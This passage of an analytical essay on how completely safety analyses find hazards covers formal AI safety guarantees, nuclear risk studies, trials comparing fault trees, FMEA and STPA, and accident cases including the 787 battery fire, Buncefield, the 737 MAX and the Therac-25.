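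An operator can limit the harm from unforeseen scenarios by starting with few vehicles, low speeds and a person ready to intervene, then relaxing these restrictions as evidence accumulates. This approach is sensible, but each relaxation puts the system in conditions that its earlier record doesn't cover.

### Formal guarantees and the incomplete model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose stronger assurance than limits and monitoring provide. A world model would describe mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification would define which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the AI meets the specification in the model, or put an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

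A proof of this kind can cover every input, including ones no tester would think of. But Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and saying that a model does so is itself a coverage claim. If the model leaves out ice, the proof doesn't apply to an icy road. If the specification prohibits collisions but not stopping in a live lane, the verifier can approve a car that strands its passengers there.

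They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a system with a proof for n steps meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and 7.5% for 30 days. The real system may do much better. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest short deployments with fresh verification before each renewal, but 30 one-day guarantees multiply to the same 7.5% unless someone corrects the model along the way. To set ε, someone also has to estimate how often the world will depart from the model in ways nobody has anticipated.

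Another of their replies is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, and explicit assumptions are easier for a regulator to challenge. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI needs to predict only what matters to its plan, while a guarantee has to cover every way the AI could cause harm.

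Later papers haven't resolved the difficulty. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that agents would learn, check formally and correct in use, but describes this as a vision. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and warns that accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a world model is safe, since errors in observation, memory or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions.

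Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system that can bring the AI to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup follows fewer safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions about the road. Like the Air Force's envelope trips, the backup would help in an unforeseen situation only if the situation changed something the monitor measures.

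## How many hazards the methods find when they are tested

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees and event trees to estimate how often a reactor core would melt and how much harm would follow. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. The trees could include only accidents that somebody had thought of. In 1977 the Commission asked a group with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review the study.

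Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that event trees and fault trees can never be complete in a mathematical sense. They wrote that the important thing is for analysts to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

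### Showing that the omissions are small

Analysts can put an upper limit on the risk from accidents they considered and set aside. If they discard 10,000 sequences of events because each would melt a core at most once in a billion reactor-years, the discarded sequences together add at most one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years. The study's team claimed that its discarded sequences added little. Lewis and colleagues had no reason to doubt this, but they hadn't checked it independently. They were less willing to accept that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little as the study claimed.

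The group had only the track record for judging the risk from sequences that nobody had thought of. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new sequence big enough to double the risk. Several hundred reactor-years of operation had produced no clear warning of an accident missing from the study, except possibly the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Some members concluded that unknown sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, but some still had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the upper limit set by operating experience.

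The arithmetic supports von Hippel. Suppose a study estimates one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and 400 reactor-years have passed without one. By the zero-event formula used for test drives, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below one per 133 reactor-years, which is 150 times the estimate. Showing that omissions don't make the true rate double the estimate would take 30,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or three centuries for a hundred reactors. The group's criterion is sensible, but nobody could have met it for the unknown part of the risk.

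### Three methods and 21 students

Comparing the lists that several analysts produce for the same system is another way to find out how much they miss. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA, and knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had done so. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three teams of seven. Each team used each method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For each task, the team had two hours of training and two hours to work, then handed in one list of software safety requirements.

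| Method | Average share of all reported requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The differences in the first column were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner concluded that STPA was the most thorough method but less efficient, because it took longer. That definition of efficiency ignores how many requirements each method produced. STPA took 32% longer than fault trees but produced nearly twice as many.

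The 44% shows that the STPA teams wrote down more requirements than the other teams, but not how close they came to a complete list. The three averages add up to exactly 100%. They would add up to more if two methods had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once. So either no two methods ever produced the same requirement, which seems unlikely for anti-lock brakes, or the total counts duplicates separately. If it does, three methods that each found every requirement would score only 33% each.

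The comparison also rests on only nine lists, three for each method. The published means, medians and spreads imply that the three fault-tree lists covered 30%, 30% and 60% of the requirement types, the FMEA lists 50%, 60% and 80%, and the STPA lists 60%, 70% and 80%. The best FMEA list therefore covered as many types as the best STPA list. Teams and systems presumably both contributed to this variation, but the study can't separate their effects because no two teams used the same method on the same system.

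The results may be biased for or against STPA. The classification of requirement types came partly from a book by Leveson, STPA's developer, which may have favoured STPA. But the STPA teams used almost all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that the sample was small and that students may not represent professionals.

Small samples are common in this field. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 people from industry and academia modelled avionics problems using ordinary fault trees and a newer variant. The numbers of correct and incorrect solutions didn't differ significantly between the two methods, but a trial this small could easily miss a moderate difference. The experiment also tested how well people modelled a problem they were given, which is easier to mark than a search for hazards.

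### Two lists for one collision-avoidance system

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compared the methods on a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Thirteen were the same, so together they found 30 different hazards.

The paper calls the results similar, and the totals are, but eight hazards came only from FMEA and nine only from STPA. A company that used only STPA would have missed 27% of the combined list, and one that used only FMEA would have missed 30%. The eight hazards STPA missed are a counterexample to Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA found everything the older methods found in every comparison. For example, FMEA's list includes an attacker posing as a measurement device, while none of the 22 STPA hazards involves an attack.

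In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, STPA missed eight of the 21 hazards that FMEA found. FMEA rated only six of the 21 as less than critical, so at least two of the eight were critical or catastrophic. This casts doubt on their hypothesis that STPA helps analysts with limited experience find the complete set of catastrophic hazards.

Some of the gaps may be due to the analyst. The paper's description of STPA includes commands that last too long, but its table of unsafe commands has no column for them. The analyst also marked "stopped too soon" as not applicable to the command that applies the brakes, perhaps assuming it was a single signal. If the brakes do need a continuing command, releasing them early could leave the car still closing on the obstacle. With only one analysis per method, it's impossible to tell how many of the 17 unshared hazards are due to the methods rather than the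 people using them. A better trial would have several independent teams apply each method to the same system.

### A blind test on reactor controls

Comparing lists shows only what one analysis found and another didn't. A known accident gives analyses something independent to be checked against. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation on STPA, describes such a check, a blind study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies. The study tested which methods could identify an accident involving high-pressure coolant injection, a system that pumps water into a reactor.

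EPRI's team discussed its work at a meeting transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). Engineers at power companies had told EPRI that traditional failure analysis was less effective on digital controls than they wanted. The team first examined each method on its own, then looked for ways to combine them. In one example, it worked down from the plant's safety functions to the parts that the digital controls could affect, and found only one valve to investigate. This could save a lot of work, since an analysis that starts from every component may run to a thousand pages.

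To save more work, EPRI suggested reusing fault trees from a plant's existing risk assessment. John Stetkar, a committee member, warned against assuming that these were complete. He had seen analysts leave out important failure modes because they assumed, without checking, that these wouldn't matter. For instance, a tree might omit a normally open valve closing by itself, although fires in many different places could cause this. EPRI's presenter agreed. Such omissions show the weakness in the Lewis criterion, since an analyst can't know that an omission is small without examining it.

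According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of a later presentation, EPRI compared six approaches, and no single one was sufficient. The collision-avoidance results fit this conclusion better than they fit the idea that one method makes the others unnecessary.

A blind test on one accident shows only whether each method finds the flaw that caused it. A method that finds half of all such flaws has an even chance of passing. A method would have to find 29 out of 29 known flaws to show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of such flaws. Even then, the result would apply only to flaws like those in the test, all of which had caused accidents that investigators could explain.

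### Why the trials set no ceiling

In the collision-avoidance comparison, FMEA found 70% of the combined list and STPA found 73%. But the published counts would be the same even if the real total were much larger than the combined list.

| Real number of hazards | Found by FMEA | Found by STPA | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 73% | 100% |
| 36 | 58% | 61% | 83% |
| 60 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

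Adding a HAZOP team to the trial would probably lower the scores of both other methods, because the team would add hazards to the combined list. A method's score therefore depends partly on what the other methods find, so percentages from different trials aren't comparable.

Trials with language models have the same limit. In the ChatGPT trial by Qi and colleagues, a hazard missing from the expert analyses couldn't count as one that ChatGPT had missed. If ChatGPT had suggested a real hazard that the experts overlooked, somebody would have had to recognise it as real before crediting ChatGPT with finding it.

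### Estimating the remainder from the overlap

Capture-recapture can give a rough idea of what both analyses of the collision-avoidance system missed. Of the 22 hazards that STPA found, FMEA also found 13, or 59%. If FMEA finds 59% of all hazards, its 21 hazards are 59% of the total:

total ≈ 21 / (13 / 22) = 21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 35.5

The two analyses found 30 hazards, so they missed about five or six. Because the sample is small, chance alone could put the number missed anywhere from zero to about a dozen.

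The estimate also depends on what counts as the same hazard. Sulaman and colleagues note that some STPA hazards are more abstract, and that two of them each correspond to two FMEA hazards. Accepting only 11 matches would raise the estimate of missing hazards to ten, while accepting 15 would give about three.

The formula requires the two teams' findings to be independent, but working separately isn't enough to make them so, because some hazards are harder for everyone to find. Suppose a system has 50 obvious hazards and 50 obscure ones, and two teams work without any contact.

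| | Obvious hazards | Obscure hazards | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance that a given team finds each one | 80% | 10% | |
| Found by each team, on average | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Found by both teams | 32 | 0.5 | 32.5 |
| Found by at least one team | 48 | 9.5 | 57.5 |
| Missed by both teams | 2 | 40.5 | 42.5 |

The formula gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 hazards, which suggests that the teams have missed about five. They have actually missed more than 42. Nearly all the overlap comes from obvious hazards, which makes each team look much more thorough than it is.

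A third team with the same abilities would help only a little, bringing the total found to about 63 hazards. Chao's formula would then give an estimate of at least seven remaining, when the real number is about 37. Adding teams doesn't help with a hazard that no team can find, whether because none of them has the necessary knowledge or because the same drawing misled them all.

Differences between teams can raise the estimate instead. If FMEA is better at finding broken parts and STPA is better at finding bad interactions between working parts, the lists will overlap less than chance would predict, and the formula will overestimate the total. If each method found every hazard of its own type and none of the other's, the overlap would be zero and the estimate would be infinite, even though the two lists together would include every hazard. Both effects are plausible for the collision-avoidance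 system, and the published counts don't show which is larger.

Capture-recapture is therefore most useful as a warning. If two teams use the same method on the same documents and their lists barely overlap, they have almost certainly missed many hazards and should keep looking.

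## Accidents whose causes were missing from the approved hazard analysis

An accident can reveal a hazard that every analyst missed, which comparing their lists can't do. Before regulators approve an aircraft or an industrial site, the company usually has to write down its hazards, their possible causes and how serious they would be. After an accident, investigators can compare that record with what happened.

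In several of the best-documented cases, the hazard was already on record in some form, but engineers had ruled out the cause that mattered, rated the hazard as mild, or never finished dealing with it. A more thorough search for hazards would not by itself have corrected these mistakes.

### A battery fire from a cause that Boeing had ruled out

On 7 January 2013, after the passengers and crew had left, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston's airport. A mechanic found flames at the connector of a lithium-ion battery. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, then grounded the US 787 fleet.

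*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the battery hazards Boeing had expected. Boeing's hazard assessment rated the release of smoke and fire as "catastrophic", which meant keeping its probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and smoke without fire as "hazardous", with a limit of one in 10 million. Boeing listed a short circuit inside a battery cell as a possible cause of smoke, but not of fire. It considered overcharging the only known way to start a fire and required protection against it.

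In Boston, a short circuit in one battery cell made it overheat uncontrollably, and the overheating spread to the other seven cells. Boeing's analysis included both the short circuit and the fire, but didn't identify the short circuit as a possible cause of the fire.

Boeing had ruled out that connection largely because of one test. In November 2006 the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through a cell to short-circuit it. The cell released smoke, and the neighbouring cells got hotter but released nothing. The test used a preproduction battery at the equipment bay's normal temperature, and the battery's case wasn't electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft. After the incidents, investigators in both countries drove nails into more batteries.

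| Test | Temperature | Battery case | Did the overheating spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | about 10–15 °C | Not grounded | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30 °C | Not grounded | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30 °C | Grounded | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 70 °C | Grounded | Yes |
| US investigators | 70 °C | Not grounded | Yes, to every cell |

Either a grounded case or a hot battery seems to have been enough to make overheating spread, although there were too few tests to be sure. The hot tests were within the battery's approved limits, since its maximum operating temperature was 70 °C. The original test would have been weak evidence even under perfect conditions. If overheating spreads after half of all short circuits, a single test has a 50% chance of missing it.

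The companies told investigators that they had done other nail tests, but no records were available. During another test in 2009, a battery was accidentally charged too fast, and one cell released smoke without affecting the rest. The NTSB didn't accept this as confirmation because the test wasn't designed to examine whether overheating spreads.

### Fourteen thousand cells without a failure

Boeing also predicted that a cell would vent, or release gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. When the second battery failed, the whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the chance of two or more venting events in that time was about one in 74,000.

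The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three cases of overheating cells in under 250,000 flight hours, at least 120 times the predicted rate. It called the original calculation "probably inappropriate".

The prediction came from about 14,000 industrial cells that GS Yuasa had already sold, none of which had failed. That sample could have been large enough. If the cells had all run continuously for four years, they would have accumulated about 490 million cell-hours. Each 787 has two of these batteries, with eight cells in each. The zero-event formula used for test drives would put the failure rate for an aircraft's 16 cells below one in 10 million hours, at 95% confidence.

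GS Yuasa's analysis didn't examine whether the industrial and aircraft cells were used in similar conditions. The company argued that a cell's failure rate depends more on how it is made than on its chemistry. In the NTSB's later tests, the heavy current needed to start the aircraft's auxiliary power unit, a small onboard engine, could overheat a connection inside a cell without the battery's monitoring system detecting it. The cells also began to heat themselves at 62 °C, eight degrees below the battery's approved limit. Boeing had set the same limit as for nickel-cadmium batteries on other aircraft.

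The general danger was well known. In 2006 the FAA wrote that lithium-ion batteries were significantly more prone than older types to internal failures that lead to runaway heating. The NTSB, quoted by FlightGlobal, found that the incident happened because Boeing failed to design against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA failed to notice this during certification.

Boeing's redesign included changes to make short circuits less likely to occur or spread. It also put the battery in a stainless steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure should contain a battery fire whatever starts it, even if Boeing still hasn't identified the cause.

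### An explosion that the depot's assessments would not have predicted

Early on 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the systems that should have prevented an overflow failed, and petrol spilled from vents in the tank's roof. A low cloud of vapour spread about 250 metres in every direction and exploded. Fires burned for several days. CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report* says that 43 people were injured.

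*Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1 (Volumes 1 and 2)*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, concludes that no major hazard assessment of the Buncefield depot would have anticipated the severity of the explosion. Experts had to run a separate research programme to work out how a petrol cloud could produce such high pressures.

A HAZOP team could easily have identified the overflow by combining the guide word "more" with the parameter "level". But a team that believed petrol vapour in the open would burn rather than explode violently would have recorded the consequence as "fire". It could then have chosen safeguards and distances to nearby buildings that suited a fire. The HAZOP table would have been complete but would have listed the wrong consequence for the overflow.

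Lord Newton, chairman of the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, writes in its *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* that the board first accepted the common view among British experts that the explosion was unprecedented. The board soon learned of other incidents elsewhere involving large clouds of petrol vapour, so better information did exist. Several independent British teams would probably have had the same gap in their knowledge.

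HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents*, done with US regulators, has since found that a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions happen in little or no wind. A depot assessment based on average wind would give little weight to the calm nights when a leak is most dangerous.

### The 737 MAX and the pilots in Boeing's analysis

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS read the angle from one of two sensors. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser but the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

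On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar fault, killing all 157 people on board.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS wrongly moving the stabiliser to its limit. Boeing rated this hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that this rating didn't require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

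The rating depended on assumptions about what pilots would do. The table's assumptions come from documents reviewed by the NTSB and in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an examination by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

| What Boeing assumed | What happened on the accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement | The same faulty reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude |
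| Pilots would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each activation | The Lion Air crew didn't fully counter the last few movements, and the Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first |
| Repeated activations would be no worse than one | MCAS acted more than 20 times on one flight and four times on the other |
| Pilots would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser | The Ethiopian crew apparently cut the power to the stabiliser while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, then restored it, and MCAS acted again |

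The assumption that repeated MCAS activations are no worse than a single one is correct if pilots fully reverse each stabiliser movement. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots reverse only 1.5, the stabiliser is three degrees out of position after three activations and corrections, which is worse than after any single activation.

Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond, but it moved the stabiliser directly and didn't simulate the faulty sensor. The pilots in these tests therefore had one fairly clear problem to solve. The accident crews had several alarms at once, most of which didn't point to the stabiliser.

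The time allowed for a response also mattered. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had considered only three seconds of MCAS movement, or 0.81 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second and could move it 2.5 degrees, which takes a little over nine seconds. The first movements on the accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds. (The NTSB says that the simulator tests did include movement to the full limit. The two accounts are compatible if Boeing assumed that pilots would step in after three seconds.)

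AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian report's conclusion that Boeing's assumptions about the crew were incorrect and inconsistent with the "major" rating. Boeing had taken these assumptions from FAA guidance and used them for all its models, so the same error could be in other approved analyses.

### How the analysis fell behind the design

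Boeing made MCAS on the 737 MAX more powerful during development. It first intended the system for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing didn't update its system safety assessment to reflect these changes because it considered high speed the critical case. According to the NTSB, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator in 2016 and left its rating unchanged. But the Joint Authorities review found no documented safety analysis of the later software versions, including the one the FAA certified.

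Boeing could also have caught the problem in its analysis of sensor failures, but it examined only the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had rated this combination catastrophic before it added MCAS, so it saw no need to repeat the analysis afterwards.

This ignores how often each failure happens. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given flight hour. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in the same hour once in 10 billion flight hours, which is well within the limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic event. If new software allows one bad sensor to cause a crash, the figure to compare with that limit is one in 100,000. The worst outcome is still the loss of everyone on board, but it can now result from a failure that is 100,000 times as likely.

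The reviewers concluded that Boeing's design process wasn't sufficient to identify all potential MCAS hazards. They also thought Boeing used hazard assessments to document an existing design when it should have used them to shape it. MCAS had no cross-check between sensors, and Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a false activation without first trying to eliminate the hazard. That was contrary to Boeing's own instructions for safe design.

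Some people at Boeing had noticed the danger. The *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic". In 2016 a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked about repeated activations and faulty sensor data. The committee found that Boeing didn't properly address these concerns and that the engineer didn't pass them on to the FAA.

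Boeing also had an incentive not to examine MCAS too closely. According to the committee, employees agreed in 2013 to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. The committee's report was written by one party's staff, which is a reason for some caution, but it cites company emails and meeting minutes.

The hazard was public before the Ethiopian crash. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. In ISO 21448 terms, the scenario had moved from unknown to known, but the response again relied on pilots. The Ethiopian crash killed 157 people four months later.

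### Hazards left open and hazards nobody listed

A British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case and presented it as finished, although many of the listed hazards were still open or unclassified. Many of those involved treated the work as a formality because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe.

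On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, an Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice over Western Australia and threw passengers against the ceiling. One of its data units had been sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack, the same measurement whose false values triggered MCAS on the 737 MAX. Unlike the 737 MAX, the A330 compared several sources and filtered out spikes, but its flight computers could accept a second spike as real if it arrived just as the filter's waiting period ended. The designers hadn't foreseen that pattern, which makes this accident a much better example of an unknown scenario than the 737 MAX. It also shows that cross-checking sensors helps but doesn't catch every false reading.

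The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is harder to classify. A self-driving test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from crossings, as she was, and it kept changing its classification of her and discarding its record of her path. Any driver could have listed this scenario, so it was unknown only in the sense that the system's designers had left it out.

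In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. Pulling over is a sensible way to avoid another hazard, a stationary car blocking a live lane. It was dangerous here because the software hadn't detected that someone was under the car. An analyst might have found this case by asking when pulling over would be unsafe, but it would be unsafe in a great many situations.

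A recall doesn't necessarily mean that a hazard was missing from the analysis. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Every American driver's handbook includes the rule about stopping for school buses, so the difficulty was presumably making the software follow it reliably.

### Which cases a better analysis would have caught

The 737 MAX is the strongest case for STPA. A team using it would have drawn MCAS and the pilots as two controllers of the same stabiliser. The team would then have had to ask when a nose-down command is unsafe and why MCAS might give one anyway. A false reading from the single sensor is an obvious answer. The team would also have had to ask what the pilots could tell from their instruments while MCAS was acting, which might have led it to consider the extra alarms.

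This case only partly supports Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds what older methods miss. An ordinary FMEA covers a sensor that reads too high, and tracing the effects of that failure to the cockpit would have revealed both the MCAS command and the alarms. The analysis fell short because Boeing split it across documents, reused parts of the previous model's analysis and didn't repeat the work when the design changed. Boeing could have taken the same shortcuts with STPA. A Boeing engineer had also asked the right questions in 2016, so better questions alone wouldn't have been enough.

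STPA would have been less useful for predicting how the 787 battery fire spread. Heat passed between neighbouring cells, and STPA's control structures don't usually show physical layout. Repeated tests of the final battery at its highest approved temperature would probably have exposed the problem. STPA might have helped more with the fire's consequences. Boeing's assessment had relied on ventilation to clear the smoke, and Leveson and Thomas describe a battery fault, apparently on this aircraft, that disabled the ventilation.

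At Buncefield, the most useful improvement would have been a search for similar accidents abroad. For Nimrod, someone needed to close the hazards already on the list. It is hardest to be confident that any method would have worked for Qantas 72, because the team would have had to think of a particular timing between two false signals. Testing the filter with a very large number of artificial spike patterns might have found that timing.

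### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened. The 2012 simulator result looks like a clear warning now, but Boeing's engineers would have seen it among thousands of other test results, most of which led to nothing.

If a safety assessment rests on 500 assumptions, each with a 99% chance of being correct, then on average five are wrong. After an accident, investigators work back from the wreckage to the wrong assumption that led to it, but the original team would have had to check all 500 with no sign of which were wrong.

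The suggestions above and demonstrations of STPA on past accidents, such as Thomas's account of the Mars lander, benefit from the same hindsight. A blind test like the Electric Power Research Institute's avoids this problem.

Some of the criticism still holds despite this objection. The NTSB says that a company should check an assumption as rigorously as the danger of being wrong requires. If errors in only 20 of the 500 assumptions would cause deaths, the team can concentrate on those 20 without knowing in advance which assumptions are wrong. Boeing could have applied this rule to the battery, since it had already rated a battery fire as catastrophic and was relying on one nail test to rule out a cause. It could also have applied the rule to MCAS, since a test pilot had told the company what might happen if a crew responded slowly.

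### Why accidents don't show how often analyses fail

Accidents also give a biased sample of hazard analyses, because a hazard that engineers find and remove causes no accident to investigate. Christopher Hart, chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, pointed out that airliners had recently averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. That record suggests that the approval process does not regularly miss serious hazards, although pilots, maintenance and spare safety margins also prevent accidents.

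The number of missed hazards doesn't reveal coverage. Suppose one industry has 1,000 hazards and its analysts find 99% of them, while another has 20 and its analysts find half. Both groups miss ten. If each missed hazard causes one accident, investigators will have ten reports from each industry, and the reports won't show that the first industry's analysts found a much larger share of the hazards.

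For the same reason, the share of accidents caused by hazards missing from the analysis is a poor measure of how well the analysis works. A railway might have 100 accidents a year, 90 from hazards on its list and 10 from hazards that aren't. If engineers eliminate all 90, the share caused by missing hazards rises from 10% to 100%, even though the railway has a tenth as many accidents and its analysts have missed no additional hazards.

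The share of accidents attributed to failures of hazard analysis would also depend on who classified them. The Boston battery fire could count as a manufacturing accident, because GS Yuasa's inspections couldn't reliably detect defects that might cause short circuits. It could also count as a design accident, because the battery's design let one cell's failure spread to the others, or as a failure of hazard analysis, because Boeing had listed both the short circuit and the fire without connecting them.

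## Whether design flaws can be given probabilities

BMW left software bugs out of its risk estimate because engineers disagree about whether software reliability can be measured statistically. The same disagreement affects any attempt to quantify unknown unsafe scenarios, since design flaws cause many of them.

One side holds that a design flaw is either there or it isn't. Software doesn't wear out, so a program that gives a wrong answer today would have given the same wrong answer to the same input on its first day. Nick Tudor, a British software engineer, took this position on a mailing list. In *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), he called it nonsense to accept that software has a "reliability" and treat it as if it failed like hardware.

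Those who assign probabilities to design flaws agree that the flaw is always present, but argue that the situations that trigger it arrive unpredictably. In ISO's example, software rejects a fast skateboarder as too quick to be a pedestrian. If a car meets such a skateboarder once every 50,000 km on average, it fails once every 50,000 km on average. In a town with a skate park, it might fail every 5,000 km. Engineers can measure either rate, but each depends on both the software and its surroundings. The rate is also of little use if someone who knows about the flaw can trigger it at will.

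The rate at which use would trigger a design flaw is a frequency, but whether a particular program has a flaw is a fixed fact. A probability that it has one can therefore express only how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion. Most of the dispute is about what evidence could justify such a number.

### How the standards divide

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a numerical limit on random hardware failures, and designers use component failure rates to calculate whether they meet it. For systematic failures, the standard lists techniques such as coding rules, reviews and testing, and recommends more demanding ones at higher levels. A team that follows the recommendations for SIL 3 can use its software in a SIL 3 function, but it hasn't measured how often the software fails.

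The standard also has an annex of non-binding guidance on existing software. The annex uses the zero-event formula to calculate how long software must have run without failure to support each level. The first three columns below come from the version in Daniels and Tudor (2022), *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence | Time needed with 1,000 copies running nonstop |
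|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 4 months |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 34 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 342 years |

Under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, developing software to a given level doesn't imply that it has a particular failure rate. The stated reason is that methods for predicting software reliability did not "provide results in which confidence can be placed". The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours therefore applies only to hardware failures, and developers address software flaws by meeting a set of development objectives.

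### The fault tree for the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and published their account in 1993.

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in 1983 with a fault tree. The analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them and that software doesn't wear out. It counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or by random disturbances such as electrical noise. AECL nevertheless assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number.

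In Texas in 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. If an operator made this change within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software missed part of it and the patient received a far too powerful beam. The flaw was always present, but operators triggered it more often as they learned to type faster, so even its rate wasn't constant. A separate flaw caused an overdose in Washington state. A counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and the software skipped a safety check whenever the counter was zero.

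An older machine, the Therac-20, had the typing flaw too. It also had hardware interlocks, so the same error merely blew a fuse.

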